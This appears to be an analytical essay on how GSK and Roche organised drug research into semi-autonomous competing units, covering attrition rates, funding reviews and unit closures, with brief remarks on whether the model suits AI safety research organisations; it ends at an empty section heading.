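# Competing autonomous research units inside pharmaceutical companies, and whether the model suits AI safety organisations

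## What does it mean for research units inside one drug company to compete?

Pharmaceutical companies run many research projects at once to find new drugs, and most of the projects fail. The companies have to decide which projects get scientists and money. Traditionally, a company has one research division under one head. Since 2000, several large companies have instead divided the work among *research units*, groups inside the company that each have their own head, scientists and budget and are responsible for finding drugs in a defined area. GSK, a British company formed in 2000 by the merger of Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, made its units compete for funds. Roche, based in Basel, kept its own research organisation separate from those of Genentech in California and Chugai in Japan, both of which it controls. Anyone who funds rival lines of research within one organisation faces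 the same choice, including organisations that study how to make artificial intelligence safe.

Research units compete in the strict sense when one unit's gain in money, staff or mandate is another's loss. Two teams racing to develop a new asthma drug are rivals only in a looser sense, since both may keep their budgets whoever wins. Drug research succeeds rarely and only after a long time, which heavily affects whether strict competition does any good.

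### From target to approved drug

A project begins with a *target*, usually a protein in the body or in a microbe that a drug might block or stimulate. Scientists screen, or test, a large collection of compounds against it, and any compound that has some effect is a *hit*. Chemists rework hits into *leads*, which act well enough to be worth improving, and then leads into a *candidate*, the molecule the company is prepared to give to people once animal studies have found no prohibitive toxicity. Many projects end before that point. GSK spent seven years on possible targets for new antibiotics, according to *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases*. Its scientists worked on more than 300 bacterial targets, showed that 160 were genetically essential to the bacteria, and screened 70 of those against the company's compound collection. Sixteen of the screens gave hits, and five gave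 leads.

Once it has a drug candidate, a company in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to begin human trials. Phase I trials test whether the drug is safe in healthy people, Phase II trials whether it works in small groups of patients, and Phase III trials whether it works in a large group. The company then files for approval (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2005, *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D*). *Proof of concept*, the first evidence in patients that a drug does what it was designed to do, usually comes in Phase II. Companies often pass a drug from research to a separate development organisation at about this point, which makes it a natural place for a research unit's work to end.

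GSK's antibiotic gepotidacin took thirteen years and seven months to get from the application to begin trials to FDA approval. The drug blocks two enzymes that bacteria need to copy their DNA (Foster, *Gepotidacin could help fight antibiotic resistance on two fronts*). The FDA's *Integrated Review* (2025) dates the application to August 2011, when GSK planned to treat pneumonia and skin infections. The first study gave single, rising doses to healthy adults. By June 2016 GSK was instead asking the agency about Phase III trials in urinary infections, and the end-of-Phase II meeting took place in April 2018. The Phase II evidence in urinary infections was thin. Overcash, Tiffany and colleagues, in *Phase 2a Pharmacokinetic, Safety, and Exploratory Efficacy Evaluation of Oral Gepotidacin* (2020), treated 22 women, mainly to measure how the body handles the drug. In two Phase III trials, about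 1,570 patients then took gepotidacin and about as many took an older antibiotic. GSK filed for approval in July 2024, and the FDA granted it on 25 March 2025. The agency also approved the drug for gonorrhoea in December 2025, according to Vanderbilt University's *Osheroff Lab provides mechanistic data in successful FDA application* (2025).

Gepotidacin was slow to develop, and its funding was unusual. *Efficacy of Intravenously Administered Gepotidacin in Cynomolgus Macaques* reports that two US government agencies with an interest in biological threats helped to pay for its development. The average drug is not much faster. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) puts the average at 14 years from first idea to launch, including 8 to 10 years between the first human dose and approval. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D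 Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025, and *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) adds that total development time matched the longest of the past decade.

### How many fail

*Attrition* is the share of projects that fail, or that the company stops, at each stage. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives pass rates for 2014 to 2023 from 10,954 programmes, each for one drug aimed at one disease. The last column below applies those rates to 1,000 programmes entering Phase I.

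| Stage | What the company has to show | Share that pass | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | The drug is safe enough to continue | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | It works in a small group of patients | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | It works in a large group | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulatory review | The evidence satisfies the regulator | 91.8% | 67 |

About 6.7% of drugs get through clinical trials, and the failure rate is highest in Phase II. A company that rewards a research unit for putting drugs into Phase I therefore rewards it before the hardest test. These figures are two years old but probably still hold, because Roland reports that success rates across the industry did not change in the latest year. He finds a much higher Phase I success rate, 75%, among small companies that use AI in their drug programmes, but the sample is small and their Phase II results are no better than other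 companies'.

Schuhmacher and colleagues found a higher average success rate, 14.3%, after following 2,092 active ingredients at 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022. GSK's rate was 9.1% and Roche's was 11.5%. Much of the gap is probably due to how attempts are counted. If a company tests a drug against four diseases and wins approval for one, Schuhmacher and colleagues record one success in one attempt, while Chancellor records one in four. Schuhmacher's sample also leaves out small biotechnology firms, which may take more risks.

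The companies' approval rates can't be used to rank how well they organise research, for example to place Roche above GSK. AbbVie has the lowest rate of the 18, at 8.1%, yet it sold the industry's most lucrative drug over the same years. Large companies also obtained about 65% of their newly approved drugs from outside between 2015 and 2021, mostly from biotechnology firms, so an approval rate reflects a company's choice of outside drugs as well as its own research.

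### Results that arrive a decade late

After its 2000 merger, GSK reorganised its research into Centres of Excellence for Drug Discovery (CEDDs), units of about 300 to 400 scientists. In 2008 it introduced much smaller Discovery Performance Units (DPUs). A drug that took the average 14 years to develop and reached pharmacies in 2014 would have begun when the CEDDs were new and arrived when the DPUs were six years old, so it is hard to say which structure should get the credit. Gepotidacin entered trials three years after the 2008 change and won approval nearly seventeen years after it. Greenstreet wrote *Change Broker* as GSK's chief strategist for research and development, a post she took up in August 2008, and she concedes in it that the industry's frequent reorganisations are expensive, painful and "sometimes not fully effective". If companies reorganise more often than they can develop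 a drug, managers order each reorganisation before they can know how the last one turned out.

Comparing units by their approvals is even harder because each runs few programmes. Suppose a unit starts ten, each with Chancellor's 6.7% chance of approval, and their outcomes are independent. The chance that none succeeds is 0.933 to the tenth power, almost exactly one half. A unit twice as good, with a 13.4% chance per programme, would still have no approvals about 24% of the time. A head of research who compared the two after a decade could easily close the better one.

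Companies therefore judge units on earlier signs, such as candidates chosen, trials begun or proofs of concept reached. These come sooner, but they are harder to read than they look. In 2006–08 more than 75% of programmes passed Phase I; in 2021–23 fewer than 40% did. Chancellor attributes much of the fall to companies that now look for signs of efficacy in Phase I and drop weak drugs there, before the expensive trials. On that reading a low pass rate can be a mark of discipline. It can also be a mark of bad drugs, and the number alone does not settle which. (His data show lower pass rates in Phases II and III too, so stricter early selection can't be the whole story.)

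### Departments and self-contained units

Under *functional* organisation, a company groups scientists by discipline, with all the chemists in one department and all the biologists in another, and project leaders borrow people from each. The head of chemistry can move staff to wherever the work is heaviest, chemists learn from each other, and the company buys each costly instrument only once. But a project leader who needs three more chemists has to persuade a department head who has many other requests, and nobody below the head of research can start or stop a whole project.

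In a self-contained unit, the chemists, biologists and pharmacologists who work on, say, lung disease all report to one person, who pays them from one budget and can drop a failing project immediately. However, the company has to duplicate equipment, and expertise is thinner because each unit has only a few specialists of each kind. The company may also lose *spillover*, the knowledge from one project that helps another, if a unit never hears what another unit learned from a failure.

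Most companies mix the two. A compound collection like the one GSK used for its 70 antibacterial screens is an obvious thing for units to share, and a central organisation usually runs large trials. Companies face a similar choice at the clinical stage. Schuhmacher and colleagues distinguish companies with a single clinical development unit from those that separate early trials from late ones. They say the split risks fragmentation and delay, but its effect on success rates still needs study.

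### Size, autonomy, competition and parallel research

A company that breaks up its research division may be changing any of four things, and accounts of such reforms tend not to distinguish between them.

*Small size* refers to the number of people in a unit. The usual hope is that everyone in a small group knows what the others are doing. *Autonomy* is a unit's right to choose its own projects, methods, hires and partners without approval from above, on the theory that the people closest to the science judge it best. Greenstreet describes GSK's plan as "putting big decisions in the hands of our scientists", which is a promise of autonomy. A company could keep that promise with units of any size, whether or not they compete for money. *Internal competition* is a contest between units for money. It is supposed to make people try harder and to move money from weak units to strong ones. *Parallel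 research* means two or more teams working on the same problem by different routes, whether or not they compete for funds. It is a hedge against failure, and its value depends on how likely each team is to fail and whether they would fail for the same reasons.

A company can have any one of these without the other three.

| Feature | What it looks like alone | At GSK or Roche |
|---|---|---|
| Small size | Head office sets the projects and the budget of a team of forty | GSK's DPUs were much smaller than its CEDDs |
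| Autonomy | A large organisation picks its own projects, on a budget no sibling can take | Roche keeps Genentech's research organisation (gRED) separate from the one in Basel (pRED) |
| Internal competition | Large departments in different fields, all run from above, bid each year for shares of one fund | GSK's Discovery Investment Board set each DPU's funding after reviewing its business plan |
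| Parallel research | One research head puts two large teams on the same disease and guarantees money to both | gRED and pRED have both worked on cancer drugs |

The features can also conflict. Competition requires someone to judge the units, and a unit whose funding depends on a board's opinion of its plan is autonomous mainly between reviews. Parallel teams benefit from telling each other what has failed, but competing for the same funding gives each team a reason to keep quiet.

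Drug companies' reforms are hard to learn from because they change several features at once. In 2008, GSK made its research units smaller and also required them to win their funding from a board. If GSK's output had then risen sharply, the cause might have been the smaller teams, the competition for funding, or a drug that chemists had started work on in 1999. An AI safety organisation that copied the competition because the reform as a whole seemed to work might be copying a part that hadn't helped.

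### Why someone in AI safety might look at drug companies

An *alignment approach* is a line of research on making AI systems act as intended, with its own methods and assumptions. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out why it produces its outputs. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. A *safety organisation* is a laboratory team, institute or non-profit whose work is AI safety research. Its head may employ both kinds of researcher on a budget too small to satisfy either. Research directors at drug companies are in a similar position. In both fields, it can take years to learn whether a choice was right, most choices turn out wrong, and well-informed colleagues disagree about which approach will work.

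A drug company that backs the wrong unit eventually finds out, because Phase III trials and regulatory review produce results that the unit's head cannot argue away. Alignment research has no agreed equivalent of these late tests. A method may do well on every model available today and fail on a more capable one. If the head of a safety organisation made rival approaches compete, they would have to allocate money based on early signs, as drug companies do, but might never get the later result that shows whether those signs were reliable.

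## How did GSK's Centres of Excellence for Drug Discovery work?

GSK set up the CEDDs because it was short of new drugs. Tadataka Yamada became head of research at SmithKline Beecham in 1999 and kept the role when the company merged with Glaxo Wellcome to form GSK. He told Foley (2004), in *Tachi Yamada, Head OF R&D at Glaxosmithkline*, that SmithKline Beecham's pipeline, its stock of drugs in development, had been surprisingly "impoverished", and that Glaxo Wellcome's turned out not to be rich either.

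The chief executive, Jean-Pierre Garnier, thought the whole industry had the same problem. According to Pink Sheet's *GSK R&D Initiative Sees Early Success*, he told investors in February 2003 that drug companies had once spent $2 billion a year and got 30 drugs past the FDA, and that twenty years later they spent $35 billion for the same number. On those figures, the cost of an approved drug rose from about $67 million to nearly $1.2 billion, and inflation explains only a small part of the rise. Garnier said this was why the two companies had merged. Many investors, however, suspected that size was the cause. *GSK to woo City with R&D presentation* (Foley, 2003) describes their worry that bureaucracy in large drug companies was stifling new ideas, and GSK's research and development division had more than 15,000 people at over 20 sites.

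Yamada thought size helps in some parts of drug research and hurts in others. A big company can afford the machines and compound collection for screening, and it can recruit thousands of patients for late trials. But he considered size "an absolute impediment" when a team is turning a lead into a candidate and testing it in small groups of people, because that work needs quick and independent people. *Crisis in the Pharmaceutical Industry and the Promise of New Biology* (Mittra, 2016) reports that he also distrusted centralised decision-making and thought the line between discovery and development artificial, though its abstract wrongly calls him the chief executive. He therefore kept screening and late trials as large operations and split the work between them into smaller units.

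This argument doesn't require the small units to compete with each other. GSK seems to have adopted competition because it was copying small biotechnology firms, which have to win funding from investors.

### What a centre could decide

GSK announced six centres in February 2001. Mittra puts the number of discovery scientists at 1,900, or a little over 300 per centre, which is consistent with the size given in Senior's *GSK Tries to Mimic Real-World Biotech*. Those scientists were only about one in eight of GSK's research and development staff. The centres later grew to 400 to 600 scientists each, according to PharmaTimes' *Drug Performance Units are an evolutionary step, says GSK* (2008).

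GlaxoSmithKline's *The Impact of Medicines*, the company's review of 2002, lists six centres, each with its own field: neurology; psychiatry; respiratory disease and inflammation; heart and urogenital disease; metabolic disease and viruses; and microbial infections, bone disease and cancer. A seventh centre, for biopharmaceuticals, followed at the end of 2003, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *GSK sets up biopharma research centre* (2003). Greenstreet recalls that each centre had its own biologists and chemists, in place of company-wide departments.

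Compounds started in the central groups, which ran the genetics and the mass screening. A centre then took a promising compound, modified it, and tested it in animals and then in people, up to proof of concept. A central development organisation ran the expensive trials that followed. From 2004 this organisation consisted of six Medicines Development Centres, which also planned manufacturing and marketing.

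| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which diseases a centre works on | Head office |
| Which targets to screen on a large scale, and with what equipment | Central groups, with machinery that the centres shared |
| Which compounds to pursue, from GSK's own laboratories or under licence from other companies | The centre |
| How to test a compound up to proof of concept | The centre |
| How to run large trials | Central development staff |
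| How much money a centre gets | Head office, from a central fund |

GlaxoSmithKline's announcement *Strategy for Growth Unveiled* (2001) called each centre "autonomous, accountable, and entrepreneurial" and said it could choose the best compounds from inside or outside the company. In practice, a centre's head controlled only the middle stages of research and development. The centre depended on central screening for many of its leads and on central development to finish the work it started. Head office could also change a centre's research areas, as it did in 2008, when a review cut the centres' 17 therapeutic areas to eight.

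Foley and Senior agree that the centres competed for central funds, but neither explains how head office decided which centres got more. The centres worked on different diseases, so head office couldn't compare two of them by which solved the same problem first. It had to weigh an antidepressant against an asthma drug. The easiest common measure is the number of compounds each centre gets through each stage, and GSK reported totals of that kind to investors. It is unclear whether GSK also used them to set budgets. Warner, in *Science in Small Hubs*, adds that the scientists had direct financial incentives, but doesn't say what earned the payments.

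When GSK announced the centres, many observers feared that they would split the company into warring camps, according to Reuters Events' *GSK's CEDD strategy is it working?*. GSK's own managers later complained about the handover from discovery to development. Yamada had disliked the line between the two, but the CEDDs only moved it to proof of concept. Because a centre's job ended there, it had little reason to ask whether anyone would buy the drug. By 2011 Yamada's successor, Moncef Slaoui, wanted to remove the line altogether, so that what insurers and health services would pay for could influence which drugs GSK pursued from the start, according to The IN VIVO Blog's *CEDD is dead long live TAU* (2011).

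### A centre with no laboratories

GSK also counted some partner companies as additional centres. There were four by early 2003 (Tanabe, Exelixis, Cytokinetics and Shionogi) and six by late 2004. Yamada told Foley that these "virtual" centres introduced "competition between the internal and the external" and might eventually supply more than half of GSK's new drugs.

But somebody had to choose between in-house and outside research, and the head of a disease centre was a poor judge. If his own chemists had spent three years on a compound, he had a reason to find fault with one from outside, a bias the industry calls "not-invented-here" syndrome.

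In May 2005 GSK created the Centre of Excellence for External Drug Discovery (CEEDD) under Maxine Gowen, who had been running its venture capital business. Like the other centres, it had its own budget and portfolio, but it had a small staff and no laboratories, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *GSK's CEEDDs* (2005). Senior puts the team at about 20 people and compares it to a venture capital firm looking after about 20 companies. Since the unit did no research itself, it had no compounds to protect. The IN VIVO Blog wrote in 2007 that the unit's managers could also, at least in theory, ignore the heads of the disease areas.

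Bias was one reason for the CEEDD. Another was that GSK's central groups were producing more targets and compounds than its own centres could develop, and the CEEDD could hand some to partners. In Vivo's *GSK's Risk-Sharing Deals to Compete with In-House R&D* describes the aim as doing more research without making the company bigger.

The CEEDD usually signed *option deals*. GSK paid a small firm a modest sum at the start, and the firm did the research and the early trials. At an agreed point, usually proof of concept, GSK could take over the drug for a much larger payment. If GSK declined, the firm kept the drug and could sell it to someone else.

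The unit's first new partner, in March 2006, was Pharmacopeia, a firm in Princeton with a library of almost 8 million compounds. Under the terms BioWorld reported, GSK paid $5 million on signing and promised another $10 million for meeting performance targets. It would then pay up to $83 million in milestones for each programme, plus royalties of at least 10%. In return, GSK got the exclusive right to run Phase III trials of the resulting drugs and sell them worldwide. If everything failed early, GSK would lose little more than the first $15 million.

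Option deals also test GSK's judgement against that of other companies. In October 2008 GSK turned down a compound from Exelixis, which soon licensed it to Bristol-Myers Squibb on what Senior calls "handsome terms". Presumably either GSK or Bristol-Myers Squibb had misjudged the compound. When a CEDD rejected an in-house compound, there was no other potential buyer unless GSK looked for one.

The deals gave small firms a reason to run the smallest trial that might succeed, because their big payment came at proof of concept. José Carlos Gutierrez-Ramos, who ran GSK's immunology centre from 2007, told Senior that he sometimes preferred to take over a drug earlier and spend the money on a proper trial himself.

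GSK kept the outside work separate only briefly. In 2007 it reorganised its infectious disease centre to run internal projects and outside alliances together, and the immunology centre soon did the same. People who spoke to The IN VIVO Blog thought this was a step backwards, because small firms would again be competing with in-house projects under the same managers. To counter this, Gutierrez-Ramos told his unit heads that a successful alliance counted as their own success. David Perry, the head of a partner firm called Anacor, had expected not-invented-here syndrome but found GSK's scientists helpful beyond what the contract required, though he admitted that everyone was cheerful because the programmes were working. This is only one favourable case, but it suggests that rewarding managers for successful alliances can partly replace a separate unit.

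The CEEDD ran through 2012 and brought in 16 alliances, according to BioCentury's *Uprooting CEEDD*. GSK said it closed the centre because its other scientists had learned to make such deals themselves.

### Three times as many drugs in Phase II

Garnier presented the first results in February 2003, when GSK's share price was close to a record low. He gave a fuller account, with impressive figures, at an investors' meeting in December, which is summarised in GlaxoSmithKline's *GSK R & D Day* (2003).

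| Measure | Earlier | Under the CEDDs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug candidates | 23 in 2001 | 41 in 2002 | Foley |
| New compounds entering Phase I | 14 or 15 a year, 1999–2001 | 25 in 2002; 32 budgeted for 2003 | Pink Sheet |
| New compounds entering Phase II | 4 to 6 a year, 1999–2001 | 13 budgeted for 2003 | Pink Sheet |
| Share of Phase I compounds that advanced to Phase II | 26% to 35%, 1999–2000 | 40%, 2001–02 | Pink Sheet |
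| New compounds in Phase II or later | 23 in October 2001 | 44 in December 2003 | GlaxoSmithKline |

The best-known claim, that three times as many drugs were entering Phase II, was based on a budget. Garnier made the claim about the whole of 2003 when the year was only six weeks old. Reuters Events reported a fourfold rise at about the same time. The claim still seems to have had some basis, since Foley reports that GSK expected to put 20 compounds into Phase II in 2004.

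It is less clear that the centres caused the rise. When GSK announced them in 2001, its head of drug discovery said the early-stage pipeline was already full, thanks to technology that Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham had bought in the 1990s. The centres therefore opened with a backlog of compounds, and some of the rise must have come from advancing those. The comparison years are also suspect because the two companies were arranging and carrying out their merger between 1999 and 2001. A recovery from that disruption would look just like a gain from better organisation.

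### Six drugs in Phase III

At the December 2003 meeting, GSK promised to bring more than 20 new compounds to Phase III within three years. Garnier said there was a good chance that GSK would be the fastest-growing drug company in 2006–08, but the shares slipped. Pharmafile's *Investors unmoved by GSK pipeline news* (2003) quotes an analysis by Deutsche Bank, which had praised the CEDDs that February. GSK planned to file 13 new compounds for approval in 2007 and 20 in 2008, but half of these were still in Phase I. The bank put the usual odds of success at that stage below 20%, so perhaps three of the roughly 16 Phase I compounds would reach the market. In Vivo's *R&D Productivity at GSK* said in January 2004 that it was too early to tell, and that the pipeline would "ripen or rot" by 2008.

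GSK had six compounds in Phase III in 2006, according to BioWorld's *Back to the future as GSK hopes to boost innovation*. A few others may have already left Phase III because they had failed or been filed for approval, but six is far below the figure of more than 20. Early in 2009 Senior called the late-stage pipeline "woefully inadequate" for a company about to lose patents on its main products. Citigroup analysts saw only one drug in it that might have very large sales, the cancer treatment ofatumumab, which the Danish firm Genmab had discovered.

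### Why the gains did not reach Phase III

GSK may have got more drugs into trials by being less choosy. Garnier told investors that in 2001 his researchers had been "heavy-duty pushing programs through faster and picking more bets", and that many of the drugs then in trials would "bite the dust". Each centre also ran the trials that decided whether its own compounds had reached proof of concept. If scientists expect money or credit for getting a drug to the next stage, some weak drugs will get there. By 2008 GSK was responding to criticism of such pay schemes across the industry, and a spokesperson told PharmaTimes that under its new rewards the company would recognise ambitious risk-taking and hold teams accountable for poor decisions.

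The share of compounds passing Phase I rose from about 30% to 40%, but a lower standard for passing could explain the rise as easily as better compounds could.

There is some evidence that GSK cared about more than volume. By the end of 2003 it was deliberately keeping drugs in Phase II for longer, to avoid expensive failures in Phase III. "Sometimes you can kill yourself by trying to be very fast," Yamada said, according to Pharmafile. However, the policy also raised one of GSK's favourite figures, the number of drugs in Phase II. If 13 drugs enter Phase II every year, there will be 26 in it when each stays for two years and 39 when each stays for three. Some of the growth from 23 compounds to 44 could therefore come from slower progress, although the policy was probably too new in 2003 to account for much of it.

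Lack of time explains the missing approvals better than the missing Phase III trials. At the usual pace, a compound that a CEDD first tested in people in 2002 would have reached pharmacies between 2010 and 2012, but GSK began splitting the centres into DPUs in 2008. One former biotechnology executive told Senior that GSK needed to give its reorganisation ten years. However, a compound already in Phase II in 2003 had three years to reach Phase III by 2006, a deadline GSK set knowing how long its trials took.

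The remaining explanation is that drug discovery was hard for every company. Hemant Shah, an industry analyst, told Warner that companies were seeking blockbuster drugs for complex diseases, and that this would stay difficult under any structure. GSK was also unlucky. It had planned to file a new painkiller, 406381, in 2006, but had to plan longer trials after Merck withdrew Vioxx, a similar drug, in September 2004.

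Ordinary failure rates explain much of the shortfall. At Chancellor's 28% pass rate for Phase II, about 71 compounds must finish that phase for 20 to enter Phase III. In December 2003 GSK had only 44 compounds in Phase II or later. Pass rates were probably higher then, and new compounds were arriving, but the promise still depended on GSK's drugs doing unusually well. At the same 28%, the old intake of four to six compounds a year would yield one or two Phase III entries a year, and an intake of 13 would yield three or four. Having six compounds in Phase III in 2006 is therefore disappointing but not disastrous, especially if much of the 2003 intake was still in Phase II.

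A combination of volume and optimism best fits the record. GSK put many more drugs into early trials, and its executives forecast as if those drugs were better than average, which they probably weren't. This doesn't show that the CEDDs made research worse. Testing that would require a comparison with similar companies that kept the old departments throughout, but Greenstreet says that other companies soon copied GSK.

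### What the defenders can claim

GSK never conceded that the centres had failed, and its spokesperson told PharmaTimes in 2008 that the model "worked well but we think we can make it work better". Greenstreet writes that GSK had 12 new compounds in development at the merger and 20 at the end of 2008, and that analysts had raised their ranking of its pipeline from seventh in the industry to first. She gives much of the credit to the CEDDs, along with smaller teams and successful licensing from outside.

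Her numbers are hard to use. GSK reported 82 new compounds in clinical trials in 2003, so the 20 must refer to a narrower group, perhaps the late-stage drugs. The analysts who ranked GSK first evidently disagreed with those at Citigroup, who said a few months later that most of the late-stage pipeline was "not considered transformational".

A stronger defence is that the CEDDs' drugs came later. The obvious early example is Tykerb, a breast cancer drug approved in 2007, but it was already in early clinical development when GSK announced the centres in February 2001. GSK showed it to investors that same day under its code number, 572016. The Independent's *GSK challenge* lists Tykerb among the achievements of Yamada's tenure, and it is evidence that GSK under the CEDDs could develop a drug, but not evidence either way on whether the CEDDs could discover one.

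Drugs that the centres discovered themselves should show up mainly in the next decade's results. By early 2012 GSK had 15 compounds in Phase III, up from six in 2006. According to BioWorld, Andrew Witty, Garnier's successor as chief executive, credited the DPUs. Yet the DPUs were less than four years old and, like the CEDDs, worked on drugs only up to proof of concept. Very few compounds could have gone from a new idea to Phase III in that time. Some of the 15 may have come from other companies, but most of those that GSK discovered must have started under the CEDDs or earlier, so Witty was probably crediting the DPUs with work done under previous structures.

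## How did GSK's smaller Discovery Performance Units compete for money, and what became of them?

Andrew Witty became GSK's chief executive in 2008 and soon began breaking the CEDDs into much smaller units. He thought drug companies had been wrong to believe they could "industrialise" research, as he later wrote in The Economist. José Carlos Gutierrez-Ramos, who ran the immunology centre, told Senior that the CEDDs were too big for their scientists to take risks or feel that the work was theirs.

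The two men, along with Moncef Slaoui and Patrick Vallance, who ran research and drug discovery, took venture capital as their model. Investors fund a young biotechnology firm in rounds, and the firm has to show progress before each new round. Gutierrez-Ramos said GSK knew what 40 to 50 people could do in two or three years on the equivalent of the first two rounds of funding. GSK therefore set up Discovery Performance Units (DPUs), funded them for three years, and made them compete for the next three years' funding.

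Each unit specialised in one disease, biological pathway or type of drug. Its scientists could make deals with outside firms and buy services wherever they liked, while GSK paid for the building and the electricity. Slaoui told Torsoli (2011) that some scientists went from working on ten projects to managing one or two.

### How many units, and how big

GSK planned units of between five and 80 scientists, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK’s Witty Looks To Biotech Model In R&D Retool*. Senior's figure of about 50 is probably a typical size. Roberto Solari, who had managed 120 people before the change, had 35 in his asthma unit. Kevin Lee had 60 in a unit working on cancer and rheumatoid arthritis, according to BioSpace's *Drugmaker GlaxoSmithKline Creates “Dragon” Culture*.

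Sources disagree on the number of units. Senior counted about two dozen early in 2009, but Fierce Biotech's *Glaxo R&D chief Slaoui outlines his formula for success* gives 38 and dates them all to 2008. Vallance later said that GSK created eight units and closed six between 2008 and 2011, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK Offers a Window Into Attempts at Biotech-like R&D*. If GSK had 38 at the end of that period, it must have started with about 36. Senior probably counted fewer because the heads of the CEDDs were still dividing up their departments when she wrote.

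Most of the units were part of a CEDD, but a few were separate. The best known of these was Sirtris, a biotechnology firm that GSK bought in April 2008 and left almost unchanged. Its former chief executive, Christoph Westphal, reported directly to Vallance. GSK also put him in charge of the CEEDD, its centre for outside deals, whose managers were supposed to have no drugs of their own to protect.

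### One funding cycle

Each cycle began with a business plan. In immunology, Gutierrez-Ramos picked four mechanisms that he thought could transform drug discovery six or seven years later, and created a DPU for each. One worked on regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system. An investment board then reviewed the plans and decided what each unit had to deliver. The immunology centre's board included two venture capitalists and two chief executives from other companies. The Discovery Investment Board, which ranked above the centres' boards, included GSK's senior managers and similar outsiders. According to BioWorld, GSK also invited payers (the insurers and health services that buy drugs) to take part in the three-year review.

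The boards tied money to milestones and could change a unit's funding during the three years as well as at the end. Separate budgets made it easier to see who was doing badly. Zhi Hong, the head of the infectious disease centre, split his antiviral researchers into an HIV unit and a hepatitis C unit. He told Senior that in a larger group, people who had a good year could cover for those who hadn't.

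GSK couldn't match the share options of a successful start-up, so Gutierrez-Ramos also offered cash to units whose programmes passed certain milestones. At the end of the cycle, a scientist's bonus could be more than a year's salary. Witty planned a further reward for getting insurers and health services to pay for a drug, which would come much later.

The first cycle ended in 2011 with two rounds of meetings. In June and July most unit heads defended their results before a panel that included Slaoui and Vallance. In late October they began returning to ask for another three years of funding and to agree new targets. Robin Carr, who ran a unit working on lung damage, told Torsoli that his meeting went very well, and that the panel already knew much of what he had to say because they had followed the work for three years. Lee had a worse time, realising halfway through his pitch that nobody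 had asked a question.

Edith Hessel's unit, which studied lung inflammation, was among those that passed. She took care to show the board that her group was "not on a fishing expedition", according to Pink Sheet. Her team had found better ways to sort patients with chronic lung disease into groups, which would make trials more efficient. It had also developed a way to find targets by starting from patients rather than from a theory of the disease, and this probably persuaded the board, in Pink Sheet's view.

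Neither of these is a drug, but the board could hardly have ranked the units by the drugs they produced. Witty expected the DPUs together to bring 30 new drugs to Phase IIb, the later and larger part of Phase II, in the following three years. With 40 units, that is an average of three-quarters of a drug each. If the units were equally good and differed only in luck, nearly half would deliver nothing in a cycle (e to the power −0.75 is 0.47), so a board that closed every unit without a drug would close many good ones.

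Slaoui seems to have understood this. He told the IN VIVO Blog that he might close a unit even if it reached its numbers, because numbers don't necessarily reflect quality. That is sensible, but it makes the contest depend on the judgement of a few people.

Mads Krogsgaard Thomsen, chief scientist of the Danish company Novo Nordisk, objected to the timetable. He told Torsoli that companies should judge researchers when a product reaches a milestone, not on an arbitrary date, because a drug takes about ten years to develop. Vallance replied that three years is enough to tell whether a project is on track. Three years is enough for some projects, but a unit that began with a new target in 2008 might still have been looking for a lead compound when the panel met.

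### Three closures

GSK published the results in February 2012. Pink Sheet's account of the later seminar gives the numbers for the 38 units reviewed. The last row is the remainder, assuming the unit that GSK split was not also one of those with a large budget change.

| Outcome | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 3 | 8% |
| Budget cut by more than 20% | 5 | 13% |
| Split in two | 1 | 3% |
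| Budget raised by more than 20% | 6 | 16% |
| Smaller change in budget, or none | 23 | 61% |

GSK also created four units, which brought the total to 40. Earlier in 2011 it had invited staff to propose new ones and received more than 50 ideas it thought worth considering. Even if all four units came from those proposals, more than nine in ten of the ideas did not become units.

Eight of the 38 units, or 21%, faced a real penalty, and only three of those closed. Vallance said the total budget for drug discovery did not change that year, so the money for the new units and the six winners must have come largely from other units. In that strict sense, the units were competing with each other.

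The risk of closure looks larger over the whole period. If Vallance's two sets of figures don't overlap, about 44 units existed at some point before the review, and GSK closed nine of them, or one in five. It closed six of the nine before the review, so a unit's ordinary dealings with its managers were at least as risky as its pitch to the board.

People could also lose their posts while their units survived. Solari had left Glaxo in 1999 because he thought its industrial approach stifled creativity, and he came back in 2007, attracted by the promise of more freedom for scientists. In the autumn of 2011 he lost his post as head of his unit, and GSK would not say why. He stayed at the company, and the unit's work on asthma continued. Westphal had told Senior that closing a unit would be "punishment for an idea, not an individual", but in this case GSK seems to have punished Solari rather than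 the idea his unit was pursuing.

### Can a unit that cannot go bankrupt behave like a biotech?

Many people doubted that GSK would close anything. One former employee, by then a senior biotechnology executive, told Senior that the need to raise the next round drives many of a small firm's decisions, and that GSK did not understand what it is like to be able to run out of money. An outside adviser made a more limited point to the IN VIVO Blog a few months before the review, saying that nobody would see the connection between data and funding until GSK shut something down.

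People at GSK disagreed about how much they wanted the units to fear failure. Westphal thought the company would close failing units but not necessarily fire anyone. When Senior asked whether GSK would rescue failing units, another executive said "I hope we always have that". A spokesperson said that threats don't help creative work, and Slaoui refused to close units just to send a message.

A good argument for the safety net is that it frees the head of a unit from investors' demands. The head of a small firm spends much of the year courting investors and has to reach the valuation the next funding round requires, which may have little to do with the drug. Art Krieg, who ran a research unit at Pfizer after it bought the biotechnology firm where he had been chief scientist, told Senior that biotech investors will withdraw funding if a drug doesn't enter trials by a certain date. At Pfizer,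 he could decide not to start the trial if the science didn't support it.

Fear of closure makes people work fast and drop distractions, but it also gives them a reason to play down bad results. Most drugs that enter Phase II fail there, so a company depends heavily on scientists who are willing to say that their drug doesn't work. The former employee's argument leaves out the possibility that a biotech's scientists are focused on keeping a weak drug in development.

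GSK protected most units from sudden closure but paid large bonuses for passing milestones, which also encourages people to judge a weak drug too favourably. To get the benefit Krieg described, it would have needed to reward scientists for stopping work on weak drugs as well.

The review settled part of the dispute by showing that GSK would close units. But a one-in-five chance of closure over about four years puts much less pressure on a unit than the risk of running out of cash, and there is no sign that anyone worked out how much pressure was right.

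### Morale and departures

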